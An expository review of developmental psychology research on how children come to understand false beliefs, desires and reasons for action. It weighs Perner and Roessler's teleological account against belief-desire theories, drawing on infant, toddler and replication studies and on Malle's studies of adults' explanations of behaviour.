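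A second explanation is that three-year-olds know Max is mistaken but can't stop themselves from answering with what they know to be true. This would make the error a failure of executive function, the set of skills we use to hold back a response or keep several things in mind. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six and found a moderate association between these skills and success on false-belief tasks. But the association doesn't show whether children need these skills only to answer the question or also to acquire the concept of belief.

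Perner and Roessler instead see the three-year-old's answer as sound practical reasoning from where the chocolate actually is. Rafetseder and colleagues extend this to belief, proposing that a pure teleologist expects people to believe what the facts give them reason to believe. A child who reasons this way will therefore say both that Max will look in the green cupboard and that he thinks the chocolate is there. The extension is less convincing when researchers ask a child what she thought was in the crayon box before she opened it, because she could remember what she thought without working out what she had reason to think.

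Results on the standard task can't show which of these explanations is right. But if children understand false beliefs and only have trouble answering, they might show their understanding in another way, perhaps long before they are three.

### Infants who seem to expect mistaken actions

In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds look longer when a person searches for an object somewhere other than where she believes it is, even if her belief is false. They concluded that infants "already possess a representational theory of mind" (quoted in Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer, *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs*, 2022). In 2007 Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that two-year-olds look towards the place where a mistaken person is about to search.

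Some explanations of these findings don't assume that infants understand beliefs. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* mentions the rule that people look for an object where they last saw it, which an infant could use without any idea of what people think. It also suggests that infants may look longer just because a scene contains a new combination of colours, shapes and movements. According to Perner and Roessler, as summarized by Moll and colleagues, infants keep a record of what each person has done with an object and expect the activity to resume where it left off when the person comes back, without considering what that person has reason to do.

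Other researchers think that infants have some understanding of belief, but a more limited one than older children have. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill credit infants with a simple system for tracking where people have encountered objects, which they call "registration". Moll and colleagues propose instead that toddlers have a practical understanding of belief. They can deal with a mistaken person while playing with her, but can't yet say, as observers, what a mistaken person will do. Both accounts would explain why a child might succeed at 18 months and fail at three years, but they are needed only if the early successes are real.

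### Repeating the infant experiments

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) tested 160 children aged 24 to 26 months in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. The team included two of the original researchers and followed the original films and procedure as closely as possible. Only about half of the toddlers looked towards the place where the person was about to act, and this proportion was similar whether or not she held a false belief.

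The replication means that the 2007 study no longer provides good evidence that toddlers understand false beliefs, as Kampis and colleagues conclude. It can't show that two-year-olds don't understand them, however. The toddlers failed to look ahead even when they could have predicted the action without considering anyone's beliefs, so the films were not a working test of whether they could predict an action based on a false belief.

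A toddler's eye movements show her understanding only if she is interested in what happens next, looks before it happens, and connects what the person she is watching knows with where that person will go. A null result may reflect a failure at any of these points, so it is more informative if toddlers look ahead correctly in an easier version of the same task.

ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between many laboratories, came closer to meeting this condition. The project tested 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, preprint). The researchers examined whether people look ahead differently when an agent knows where something is than when she doesn't, which is a simpler question than whether they understand false beliefs. Adults did, but toddlers did not show the difference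 the researchers had predicted, although toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to an agent's goal.

The pilot results suggest that children under two and a half can use a goal to predict an action, which the 11-month-olds in Ganglmayer's multi-laboratory study failed to do. The main result is harder to dismiss than Kampis and her colleagues' result, because adults' eye movements did distinguish the two cases. The study also included over 500 toddlers, so it is unlikely to have missed a large difference by chance. But it is not obvious where an agent should go if she doesn't know where the object is. A toddler might notice her ignorance and have no expectation about what she will do, or expect her to find the object by luck. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether toddlers lack the understanding or only failed to show it.

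### Mistaken or merely ignorant

Even when an experiment does replicate, children may be doing something simpler than ascribing a false belief. Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, repeated a 2001 experiment by Wendy Garnham and Perner with a new condition. They tested 81 children, 50 about three years old and 31 about four. A hungry toy bear lived in a house with two slides, each leading to a box, and the child had to catch her with a sieve at the bottom of the right slide. In one condition, the bear saw an experimenter put food in one box and a puppet move it to the other. In another, she saw only the experimenter put the food in the first box, so she falsely believed it was still there. In the new condition, she saw neither event and did not know where the food was.

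When the bear had seen everything, 79 per cent of children put the sieve under the slide that led to the food, compared with 46 per cent when she was mistaken. This difference repeats the 2001 finding and appeared even in younger children who failed the standard task. But 46 per cent is no different from guessing, so once the bear had missed the move, the children as a group had no clear expectation about where she would go. A child who understood what the bear believed should have expected her at the empty box.

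Barone and colleagues suggest that children follow a rule linking seeing with knowing, in which someone who has seen what happened will succeed and anyone else's behaviour is unpredictable. If so, children should treat a mistaken bear and an ignorant bear alike. They did on most measures, hesitating for about as long in both conditions and showing no reliable difference in where they looked first. However, the rule doesn't explain why significantly more children put the sieve on the side with the food when the bear was ignorant (65 per cent) than when she was mistaken.

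The children who failed the standard task were the ones who tended to choose the full box for the ignorant bear. Barone and her colleagues point out that the food gives the bear an objectively good reason to go there, whether or not she knows about it. A pure teleologist would reason this way, but she should also have expected the mistaken bear to go to the full box. In the standard task, 76 per cent of the younger children did say that a mistaken character would look in the full box. Perner and Roessler therefore need to explain why children who apparently reason from the facts when they answer a question don't do so consistently when they hold a sieve. Their proposal about records of past activity might help, but they would also have to explain why the children were at chance rather than favouring the empty box.

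The comparison is also limited because the bear was within earshot when the puppet moved the food, so some children may have thought the bear knew more than she did. Barone and her colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and they recommend a larger study with statistics that can measure evidence for a null result.

Older children may also rely on a rule about ignorance. If a child assumes that anyone who doesn't know where something is will go to the wrong place, she will pass a standard false-belief task with two boxes, since the wrong place is the empty one. But she will make the wrong prediction if she applies the rule to someone who is right. William Fabricius and his colleagues reported in 2010 that many four- and five-year-olds who passed false-belief tasks failed true-belief tasks, saying that someone who was right about an object's location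 would look in the other place. If Fabricius is correct, many children pass the standard task before they understand belief.

Nese Oktay-Gür and Hannes Rakoczy argued in 2017 that the question misleads these children. When everyone in the story knows where the object is, it is odd for an adult to ask where someone will look, and a child may suspect a trick. In their study, children did much better when the task made the question less odd. The results from the bear game fit this explanation, since no one asked the children a strange question and most of them caught the well-informed bear in the right place. But most of them were only about three, and difficulty with true-belief tasks appears mainly after children start passing false-belief tasks.

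### Helping a man who is looking in the wrong box

Evidence about toddlers comes from how they help people as well as from their eye movements. In 2009 David Buttelmann, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello tested whether 18-month-olds take a man's beliefs into account when they help him. A man put a toy in a box and an experimenter moved it to a second box. The man then tried and failed to open the first box. If he had been out of the room during the move, the toddlers tended to get the toy for him from the second box. If he had watched the move, they tended to help him open the first box, which was empty.

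The man did the same thing in both cases, so the toddlers couldn't have worked out his goal from his movements alone. Buttelmann and his colleagues concluded that the toddlers had considered his beliefs. A man who thinks his toy is in the box is probably trying to get the toy, whereas a man who knows the box is empty must want the box for something else. If the researchers are right, 18-month-olds can use what someone believes to infer what he wants. Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating the study. Moll and colleagues cite two partial replications and one failure.

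Beate Priewasser, Eva Rafetseder, Perner and a colleague offered a different explanation, which Jacob criticizes in his article for Cognition and Culture. On their account, when the experimenter moves the toy behind the man's back, the toddlers see a trick or a hiding game. They assume that the toy is his and that he will want it when he returns, so they correct him when they see him at a box that doesn't contain it. When he has watched the move, there is no game, and he may just want to open the box. If this is right, the toddlers don't rely on his beliefs in either case.

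Jacob objects that toddlers could not see the move as sneaky unless they thought the experimenter was trying to give the man a false belief. If she had simply put a toy in a box while he was out, he would not have known where it was, but no one would have called her sneaky. In a comment on the article, Priewasser, Rafetseder and Perner reply that young children love hide-and-seek long before they understand that they must keep the other player from knowing where they are. Their reply is plausible, because a toddler can enjoy seeing someone hide a man's toy without considering where he thinks it is.

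He also objects that the theory is about how children understand other people's reasons, whereas the toy's location is the toddler's own reason for opening the second box. But on Perner and Roessler's account people can share reasons, so the facts that give the man a reason to go to the second box also give the toddler a reason to get the toy for him.

Priewasser and her colleagues tried to test the two explanations by adding a third box, which had never held the toy. The man left, the experimenter moved his toy from the first box to the second, and when he came back he tried to open the third. A toddler who ascribes beliefs should realize that he thinks the toy is in the first box, so he can't be looking for it in the third. Priewasser and her colleagues argue that she should therefore help him open the third box. Most toddlers got him the toy instead. When the man had watched the move,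 most helped him open the third box.

Jacob denies that toddlers who ascribe beliefs would have to help with the third box. They might already have decided that the man wants his toy, be puzzled by what he is doing, and conclude that the most useful thing they can do is give it to him. Jacob seems right that the experiment doesn't refute his view, but his answer weakens the original evidence. As Priewasser and her colleagues point out in their reply, if toddlers can know that the man wants his toy before they see which box he tries, they can help him without working out his goal from his belief. Unless helping in this way requires understanding false beliefs, the helping study doesn't show that toddlers understand them. Jacob's case therefore depends on his claim that recognizing a sneaky move requires ascribing a false belief, which neither experiment tests.

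### False beliefs and counterfactual questions

The experiments with toddlers can show at most that pure teleology is enough to explain what young children do. Perner and Roessler make a more distinctive prediction, that understanding false beliefs depends on counterfactual reasoning.

In 1998, Kevin Riggs and his colleagues told three- and four-year-olds a version of the chocolate story in which Max's mother uses some of the chocolate for a cake and puts the rest away in a new place. Children who could say where Max would look could usually also say where the chocolate would be if she had not baked a cake. The two abilities were correlated even after the researchers controlled for age and language. Later studies have found the same correlation, including some that also controlled for memory or inhibition. Children tend to find the counterfactual questions slightly easier than the false-belief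 ones.

But a child who can't set aside what she knows will get both questions wrong by saying where the chocolate really is. To learn more, researchers needed a story in which poor counterfactual reasoning leads to a different mistake.

Rafetseder and Perner asked children about two puppets who walk across a clean floor in dirty shoes. Would the floor be clean if one of them had taken her shoes off? Adults say no, because the other puppet would still have dirtied it, but over 80 per cent of five- and six-year-olds say yes. These children change the fact that the question mentions but forget to keep the other facts as they were. They break what philosophers call the "nearest possible world" constraint, which says that when we suppose one thing had been different, we should keep everything that doesn't depend on it the same.

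In *Belief and Counterfactuality*, Rafetseder and Perner turned the footprints into a false-belief task. Ben leaves blue footprints on the floor and goes outside, and then Sarah leaves red ones. Children chose from four pictures of the floor to show what Ben thought it looked like, and what it would have looked like if Sarah had not walked on it in dirty shoes. The correct answer to both questions is a floor with only blue footprints. Children's answers to the two questions had a partial correlation of .51. They rarely chose the picture of the floor as it really was, the mistake we would expect if their main problem were holding back what they know.

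### Sweets on a high shelf

Rafetseder and colleagues looked for the same kind of mistake in children who had long since mastered the ordinary false-belief task. They told 60 children aged seven to 14, and 20 adults, a story about a mother who puts sweets on a high shelf. Her tall son can reach the shelf but her small daughter can't, and whoever gets the sweets takes them to his or her own room. One day the boy takes the sweets, ducking as he goes in and out, so that his mother thinks she has seen the girl. The researchers then asked two questions:

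1. Where does the mother think the sweets are now?
2. If the girl had come instead of the boy, where would the sweets be now?

The answer to both is "on the high shelf", because the girl could not have reached them. Many children answered "in the girl's room". All of them knew the mother thought the girl had been in the kitchen, so they understood that the mother was mistaken, but they wrongly inferred what else she would think as a result.

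In an easier version, the mother put the sweets within reach of both children and mistook the girl for the boy. A participant who forgot to keep the other facts the same would still get the right answer, since the boy could have taken the sweets wherever they were. Seven- and eight-year-olds answered over 90 per cent of the belief questions correctly in this version, but only 20 per cent in the difficult one. In the difficult version, 12- to 14-year-olds were right 70 per cent of the time and adults 85 per cent. Answers to the belief and counterfactual questions in that version were correlated (r = .56, or .47 after allowing for age). About half of the participants gave the same type of answer, right or wrong, to all four questions in two such stories.

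A second experiment had 85 participants, mostly aged four to 12, and used a simpler story. The sweets fall off the shelf and a dog takes them into the garden. The mother doesn't see this, but she does see her son leave the kitchen, and he always takes any sweets he finds to his room. So she should think they are in his room, which is also where they would have been if they hadn't fallen. The correlation was higher, at .73, or .56 after allowing for age. However, many children answered "on the shelf" to both questions, which is a less clear-cut error because the questions left out the word "now". A child could reasonably have thought the questions were about where the sweets were before the boy came in, and this misunderstanding would also make the answers match.

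The first experiment avoids this problem, and several rival theories have trouble explaining its result. If children couldn't hold back what they knew, they would say that the sweets were in the boy's room. If the story overloaded their memory, we would expect a variety of mistakes instead of one in particular. On Gopnik and Meltzoff's theory, children infer what the mother believes from what she saw, without supposing anything false, so they should have no reason to make the same mistake as they do when answering a counterfactual question.

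Simulation theory has a different difficulty. A child who imagines being the mother should think, "I put the sweets on the high shelf, my daughter came in, she can't reach them, so they are still there." The mother isn't reasoning counterfactually, because she really thinks that her daughter came. In an earlier study, even three- to five-year-olds could say where the sweets would be if the girl came, when asked before anyone had taken them. If children reason as the mother does, the belief question should be no harder than the question in that study.

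Donald Peterson and Kevin Riggs had proposed another account, in which a child answers both kinds of question by temporarily removing a fact from her store of information. This explains why the answers are correlated, but not why the high-shelf story is so much harder than the easy one, because the child has to make much the same change to her information in each.

A simulation theorist could reply that a child who pretends to be the mother already knows that the boy took the sweets. She has to keep this knowledge out of her reasoning about the girl, which may be what makes the counterfactual question hard. The younger children in the earlier study had no such conflict when they answered about the future. A supporter of the belief-desire model could say that the child can use the rule about seeing and believing to work out only that the mother thinks the girl came. To find out what the mother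 concludes from this, the child has to rely on her own reasoning about girls and shelves, and any weakness in that reasoning will affect her answer. In both replies, children use suppositions about the world to fill in other people's beliefs. Neither theory originally included this, but it doesn't seem to conflict with anything central to either.

A simpler possibility is that children learn a routine from the story, in which the girl comes for sweets and the sweets end up in her room. A child who loses track of the shelf may fall back on this routine whether the question is about what the mother thinks or what would have happened. Rafetseder and her colleagues reply that in an earlier study, reminding children where the sweets had been didn't help them with the counterfactual question. This makes simple forgetting unlikely, but children could still remember the shelf and fail to see that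 it matters.

The sweets story does require children to suppose something false. The mother thinks that the girl came, and the child must reason from that falsehood, not just leave out a fact that the mother doesn't know. This supports the "in-perspective" part of teleology-in-perspective. The evidence for the "teleology" part is weaker, because the researchers asked where the mother thinks the sweets are, and a child can work that out from who can reach which shelf without considering whether anything is worth doing. To test whether children understand mistaken people through reasons for action, researchers would need to vary what people in the story find worthwhile as well as what they have seen.

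## Whether young children understand that people value different things

In most false-belief stories, it is clear what the mistaken person wants. Max wants his chocolate, and the child only has to work out where he will look for it. Stories and games in which people want different things better distinguish the belief-desire model from the evaluative teleological model, because the two models make different predictions about whether three-year-olds will find these tasks hard.

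According to Henry Wellman, children understand desires first and beliefs only at around four. A three-year-old who wrongly sends Max to the full cupboard should therefore still understand that two people can want opposite things. Perner and Roessler predict that she won't. If she is a pure teleologist, she can't make sense of a goal she sees no point in, or of two people whose goals can't both be worth achieving. She should start to understand such people at about the same age as she understands Max's mistake, because both require her to reason within a view she doesn't share.

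In *Do children understand desires before they understand beliefs?*, Proft, Hoss and colleagues (2021) list several reasons why children might understand desires first. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so a child may need self-control to override this standard when she ascribes a false one. She may also have had more practice with conflicting wishes than with conflicting opinions. And when people explain what someone did, they mention desires much more often than beliefs.

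### Broccoli and crackers

The best-known evidence that toddlers understand desires comes from Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), *Early Reasoning About Desires*. Infants aged 14 and 18 months watched an adult taste two foods, looking happy about one and disgusted by the other, and then chose which one to give her. The foods were broccoli and Goldfish crackers, and most infants preferred the crackers (Doan and Denison, 2015, *Learning to reason about desires*). The adult's taste was sometimes the same as the infant's and sometimes the opposite. Only the opposite taste is a good test of whether infants understand her desire, because an infant who gives everyone crackers will also please an adult who likes them. The 14-month-olds offered whatever they liked themselves, while the 18-month-olds gave the adult the food she had enjoyed, even if they disliked it.

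Many psychologists conclude that 18-month-olds already think of desires as subjective. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) cite the experiment as the leading example of work that dates this understanding to the second year, but add that other evidence about infants suggests a conflicting account.

Roessler and Perner accept the result and use it to support their own theory. On their reading, the infant learns the fact that broccoli is pleasant for this woman, just as getting wet is pleasant for a frog. They could say the same about two-year-olds, who know that people are sad when they don't get what they want.

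This reply seems fair, because nothing in the experiment requires the infant to think the adult is wrong about anything. Their desires don't conflict either, since the adult can have the broccoli and the infant can have the crackers. A better test would need two desires that can't both be satisfied, or a desire for something the child thinks is bad.

### Taking beads from a rival

Priewasser, Roessler and Perner (2013), in *Competition as rational action*, tested 71 children aged three to five with a competitive game. Three children took turns to roll a die and put that number of beads on their own stands, and the first to fill their stand won. The experimenters told them they could take the beads from a basket or from another player's stand.

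A child gets the same number of beads either way, so the only advantage of taking them from a rival is that it sets the rival back. Perner and Roessler expected children not to see this reason for the move until they could understand that the players disagree about which outcome is desirable.

*The practical other* reports that children who passed the false-belief test took beads from rivals two and a half times as often as children who failed it. False-belief performance still predicted taking beads after the researchers controlled for age, verbal intelligence, working memory and inhibitory control, so the link is not due only to older or more self-controlled children doing better at both tasks.

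The University of Warwick's *Will to win forms at four years old*, a press release about the study, adds that children who failed the false-belief test didn't retaliate when a rival took their beads. Roessler considered this especially significant. These children had just had beads taken from them, so they can't simply have failed to think of doing the same. The press release also says that very few of them showed any tendency to take beads from rivals. But according to the ratio in *The practical other*, they did so 40 per cent as often as the children who passed. Either a handful of them did most of the taking, or taking beads was fairly uncommon in both groups.

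### Left or right at the fork

Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had come to the opposite conclusion in 2007. They drew on a type of story, dating back to an unpublished 1991 report, in which two people in a boat reach a fork in a river and one wants to go left and the other right. Researchers ask children what each person wants and how each feels once the boat has turned. Proft and colleagues report that in several studies three-year-olds answered these questions well, though they mostly failed standard false-belief tasks. Wellman's account predicts this result, which counts against the view that children come to understand desires and beliefs together. Perner and two colleagues defended that view in a 2005 chapter on conflicting desires and the German word for "want".

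Priewasser and her co-authors replied that a child can answer the boat questions without thinking about both passengers' desires at once. The child can work out that turning left would be good for one passenger, forget about him, and then work out that turning right would be good for the other. In the bead game, by contrast, a player has a reason to take a rival's beads only because the rival is also trying to win.

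We can describe the difference by what each option gives the two people. In the boat, one option gives the first passenger what he wants and the second nothing, or (1; 0), and the other gives (0; 1). Each passenger can choose without considering the other. In a competitive game, the options might be (1; 0) and (1; 1). The first player gets the same amount either way, so she has grounds for preferring (1; 0) only if she wants to finish ahead of the second. Taking a rival's bead is harsher still, because the rival loses something, giving (1; −1).

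The reply creates a problem for Perner and Roessler's prediction about the beads. The prediction assumes that young children can't accept that incompatible outcomes are each good for someone, but on this account of the boat stories, three-year-olds seem to accept this. They might instead struggle with the bead game because they find it hard to see a rival's progress as an obstacle to their own, which is a difficulty with understanding means rather than what is desirable.

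The two lines of research also differ in how children showed what they understood. In the boat stories, children answered questions about other people, whereas in the bead game they had to take something from a child sitting next to them. They might have been too shy or polite to do this even if they understood the point of it.

### A race against a puppet

Proft and colleagues tried to separate these differences by varying both in one experiment. They had 81 three-year-olds race a sticker-eating puppet across a painted river to win a sticker. Each player needed two blocks as stepping stones. A wheel of fortune pointed to one of two trays, and the players received the blocks on that tray. In one version, one tray held a block for the child and the other held a block for the puppet. In the competitive version, one tray held a block for the child only and the other held a block for each player.

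On some trials, the experimenter asked which tray the child wanted and which one Sticky wanted, and later asked whether each was happy or sad about the result. On others, the child only chose a tray. The children also heard two false-belief stories, and 60 of them gave a wrong answer to at least one.

Even these 60 children did better than chance at saying what each player wanted. Proft and colleagues counted a trial as correct only if the child was right about both players, so a child who guessed would average 0.5 out of two trials. The children averaged 1.12 when only one player could receive a block and 0.81 in the competitive version. Their scores on the desire questions were unrelated to their scores on the false-belief stories (r = −.05). Proft and colleagues conclude that children understand desires before beliefs, and that the bead game had underestimated what three-year-olds know.

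The evidence from the competitive version is weaker than it looks, because a child who considers one player at a time would do better than one who guesses about both. Sticky receives a block from only one tray, so a child who considers only his block will always be right about him. She receives a block from either tray herself, so if she doesn't care about beating him, she may pick one at random. She would then be right about both players on half of the trials, for an average of 1.0. The children who had failed a false-belief story did no better than that, so their answers are consistent with considering one player at a time, as Priewasser and her co-authors had suggested.

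The children's own choices fit this explanation too. They tended to choose the tray that favoured them when the alternative was a block for Sticky alone, but not when the alternative was a block for each player. Proft and colleagues offer other explanations for the competitive version. It gives children more to keep track of. And because each player needed two blocks, a child who shared in the first round could still win in the next one, so sharing was hardly a mistake. Children whose tray held a block for each player had just moved a step closer to the prize, which also explains why they seldom said they were sad, the answer the researchers had counted as correct.

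Proft and colleagues also suggest that kindness interfered. In 2009 Celia Brownell and her colleagues found that even two-year-olds tend to choose an option that rewards both people over one that rewards only themselves, if the other person has said she would like some. Sticky had likewise made clear that he wanted the prize. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't favour Wellman's account. Perner and Roessler, who think that one person's reasons can be another's too, would also expect a child who is a pure teleologist to share when she loses nothing by it, so we can't tell from her sharing whether she understands Sticky's desire as subjective.

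The experiment is good evidence that three-year-olds can say what two people want when only one of them can have it. It doesn't show that they understand why someone would want a rival to do badly. It also doesn't overturn the bead study's correlation, because Proft and colleagues tested only three-year-olds, most of whom failed the false-belief stories, and they combined the two versions of the game when they looked for a correlation.

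### Competition as a difficult setting

Children may show less of what they understand when they compete. Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) found in *A Cooperation Advantage for Theory of Mind in Children and Adults* that young preschoolers were better at giving someone a false belief when cooperating than when competing. *Competition in Early Childhood*, a systematic review, reports a similar advantage for cooperation when children reason about different desires and what other people can see.

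The bead study's correlation could arise even if Wellman is right. Suppose children understand other people's aims weakly at three and firmly at five. If competition makes this understanding harder to use, only children who have it firmly will use it against a rival, and most of them will also pass false-belief tests. To rule this out, researchers would need a task in which children must understand a conflict between two people without taking part in it.

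Priewasser and Perner designed such a task. Scientia's *Child's Play*, an article their own side paid for, described it while the work was in progress. One puppet wants to drive a truck of food to some animals, and another doesn't want the animals to eat. The driver can take a short road, which the other puppet can block with a gate, or a long road with no gate. Children who had passed the false-belief test said the driver should take the long road, and those who had failed chose the short one. *Competition in Early Childhood* also lists understanding sabotage among the abilities associated with false-belief understanding.

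Politeness can't explain this result, because the child isn't taking anything from anyone. But the task requires her to predict what the second puppet will do and plan the driver's route around it, so she might know what both puppets want and still choose the short road. The second puppet's aim is also nasty, so she could be struggling with the conflict between the puppets or with why anyone would want animals to go hungry.

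The same article mentions an analysis of over 100 children's games. The manufacturers' recommended ages fitted the theory's prediction that games involving sabotage are for children over four. But manufacturers presumably also consider how well children can count, wait their turn and cope with losing, so the recommended ages add little to the experimental evidence.

*The practical other* also cites an experiment in which three- to five-year-olds had an apple and an unfamiliar inedible object in front of them, and a puppet asked them for the "heku", a made-up word. Children usually assume that a new word refers to a new thing. When they had heard that the puppet was very hungry, most five-year-olds gave it the apple, but the younger children still gave it the inedible object. In a later study, only children who passed a false-belief test preferred to give the apple.

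This is odd evidence for pure teleology, since hunger is a fact that should give a young child a reason to hand over food. Perner and his colleagues answer that "apple" and "heku" express two perspectives on the same thing, and that a young child can't adopt both. They may be right, but then the difficulty is with names, and the experiment doesn't test how children understand what other people value.

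### Wicked desires

Someone's desire can also conflict with what the child thinks is good. In 1996 Nicola Yuill, Perner and their colleagues studied how children understand people with wicked desires, as Felix Warneken and a colleague did in 2014. Suppose a boy wants to hit another child with a ball, and does. An observer who thinks about his desire will expect him to be pleased. A pure teleologist can find nothing good about what happened, so she has no grounds for expecting anyone to be pleased.

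Proft and colleagues point out two limits of this work. The studies didn't compare children's answers with their understanding of false beliefs, so they can't show whether the two develop together. Children were also asked only how the wicked person would feel. In the river game, children found it harder to say how a player felt than what he wanted, so a child who gives the wrong answer about a wicked person's feelings may still know what he wanted. She may also think he ought to be sad, and so say that he is.

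Even if Wellman is right that children understand desires before beliefs, there are some aims they can't understand until they understand belief. Blomberg, Lonquich and colleagues (2025) discuss people who, because they are misinformed, do something intentionally under one description but not under another. If Max picks up his neighbour's umbrella thinking it is his own, he intends to take the umbrella in his hand but not to take his neighbour's. Blomberg and colleagues argue that to understand such cases, a child needs the ability that false-belief tasks measure, along with other abilities. So before they understand belief, children could at most understand aims that don't depend on a mistake.

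### Toddlers who help

Toddlers help other people long before they pass any of these tests. Roessler and Perner quote Warneken and Tomasello's observation that if an adult drops something and reaches for it, infants of 14 to 18 months will toddle over, pick it up and give it back. Psychologists call this instrumental helping because the infant helps the adult achieve a practical goal. Margarita Svetlova and her colleagues tested children of 18 and 30 months and found that children reliably help in this way before they reliably respond to someone's distress. The researchers therefore wondered whether the younger children cared about the adult at all, or just enjoyed joining in or wanted approval.

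The usual explanation of why a toddler helps an adult reach a pen is that the toddler works out what the adult is trying to do and also has a motive to help. Either could exist without the other. Hobbs and Spelke describe a helper's goal as realizing the goal of the person she helps. On the usual explanation, the toddler needs only to identify the adult's goal and adopt it, without judging whether it is a good one.

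Roessler and Perner think toddlers' helping depends mainly on a single ability. On their view, a toddler who sees why it would be good for the adult to have the pen already has a reason to pick it up. They think 18-month-olds do care about the adult but respond to her practical needs, which may be easier to recognize than her emotional ones. Toddlers may still not help if they are distracted or have something better to do, and infants help some people more readily than others.

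The two accounts make different predictions about development. If understanding a goal and being disposed to help with it depend on each other, they should appear together, but separate abilities could appear months apart. Infants seem to expect efficient action before the age at which Warneken and Tomasello report helping, but this gap doesn't decide between the accounts. Roessler and Perner can say that an infant may expect a cartoon circle to take the short route without seeing any reason for it to go there, and a baby who can't walk can't fetch a pen even if she wants to help.

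A better test of the accounts would use a goal that looks pointless to the toddler. Suppose an adult is trying to drop her own dry mittens into a puddle but can't quite reach it. If toddlers only need to identify a goal and adopt it, they should help her about as readily as they help someone who is trying to get her mittens out. If Roessler and Perner are right, toddlers who see nothing good about wet mittens should be puzzled by what she is doing and more likely to keep the mittens dry than to help her soak them.

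## How adults explain what people do

Adults can ascribe beliefs and desires when they need to, but Josef Perner and Frank Esken think they usually explain actions without doing so. In an example that Peters quotes from them, Bernhard the baker gets up at three in the morning because he has to have the bread ready by seven, which he can only do if he gets up at three. This explains an odd habit without mentioning anything Bernhard wants or believes. Perner and Esken take such explanations to be the standard kind and reserve mentalizing for special cases.

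This is partly a claim about frequency, so psychologists can test it by collecting and counting explanations. Bertram Malle and his colleagues have done this on a large scale.

### Malle's coding scheme

In *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior*, Malle (2000) sets out questions for researchers who classify explanations. The first is whether the explainer regards the behaviour as intentional. If not, the explainer is only citing a cause, as when someone says that Anne yawned because she hadn't slept enough.

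An explanation of intentional behaviour may cover only how the agent managed it. In "Phoebe got all her work done because she had a lot of coffee", the coffee explains Phoebe's success but not why she was working. Malle calls it an enabling factor. Other explanations cite something that led the agent to act. If she had it in mind when she decided to act, it was her reason. If she didn't, it belongs to what Malle calls the "causal history" of her reasons. "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy" gives a causal history, since Kim presumably didn't consider her laziness and conclude that she should stay at home.

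Malle divides reasons into desires, beliefs and "valuings", which are likings and dislikings such as enjoying skiing. A speaker can state a reason with or without a verb for the state of mind. Malle counts the reason as a belief whether the speaker says that a woman went to a café because she thinks it has the best cappuccino or simply because it has the best cappuccino. If someone says that he went back into the house "to get my wallet", the researchers supply the missing "I wanted" and record a desire.

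These rules partly determine how often adults appear to explain actions by mental states. Malle usually counts "I had to" as a desire, because he takes it to imply a wish to meet the obligation, and sometimes as a belief about the obligation. Either way, he would count Perner and Esken's explanation of the baker as a mental state, along with "it's fun", which Roessler and Perner treat as a fact about value. Under his rules, "in order to stay dry" is also a desire, whereas the goal-based model treats it simply as a goal.

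### What people said

Peters bases his case on Malle's totals. In five studies with more than 700 participants and 6,000 explanations, reasons made up 80 per cent of people's explanations of their own actions and 60 per cent of their explanations of other people's.

Malle, Knobe and Nelson's *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007) describes six studies in detail. In one, 139 students recalled behaviour they had recently tried to explain, and in another, 221 students explained common acts chosen by the researchers. In a third, the researchers recorded 76 students talking in pairs about upsetting or confusing events and picked out 597 unprompted explanations. In the other three, nearly 400 students explained surprising or puzzling actions, 50 explained what they and another person had done in a conflict, and 29 explained their own actions in a story from their lives.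 Strangers who had heard recordings of the conflicts and stories also explained the same behaviour.

The table shows the average number of explanations of each kind that people gave for someone else's intentional actions. The last two columns cover only cases where they gave a belief as a reason.

| What observers explained | Reasons | Causal histories | Beliefs without "she thought" | Beliefs with "she thought" or similar |
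|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour they had tried to explain | 0.70 | 1.14 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Common acts, such as telling a lie | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Behaviour that came up in conversation | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| A stranger's puzzling action | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| A puzzling action by someone they knew well | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| The other person's behaviour in a conflict | 1.45 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
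| A stranger's behaviour in a recorded story | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

Adults often explain actions by giving reasons, but they also cite causal histories too often for any of the three models to cover nearly everything they say. If someone is said to stay at home because he is lazy, his laziness is not a goal, and it doesn't make staying at home worthwhile. It isn't a belief or a desire either, although a lazy person may have desires that a keener one lacks. Peters makes this point against anyone who hopes to count causal histories as evaluative teleology, but it also limits how much of ordinary explanation the belief-desire model covers.

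The last two columns give Perner and Esken some support. In ordinary conversation, observers who cited a belief left out the mental verb more than twice as often as they used it. They used it more often than not when they recalled behaviour they had tried to explain, or a stranger's puzzling action. We would expect this pattern if people turn to mental states mainly in unusual cases. The comparison is rough, because the studies differed in many ways and the researchers didn't design them to test it. All the participants were North American, and most were students.

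### "Because it was raining"

Suppose an observer says that Max took his umbrella because it was raining. Perner and Esken would say she is citing the rain. If Max had the rain in mind, Malle would say she is citing his belief about it and leaving "he thought" unsaid. If not, Malle would count the rain as background, as he does the weather when someone says that Anne invited Sue to lunch because it was sunny. The observer's words alone don't show which classification is right.

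Malle therefore includes the disputed explanations in his total when he reports that most explanations of intentional action cite reasons. His team also counts them in its calculation that 44 per cent of all explanations, including those of unintentional behaviour, cited the agent's reasons and another 23 per cent mentioned other mental states. Malle and colleagues conclude that people are "mentalists", but the figures can't settle the disagreement about what people mean when they cite the weather. They do count against an older view in social psychology that people mostly explain behaviour by character, since only 5 per cent of explanations mentioned a stable trait.

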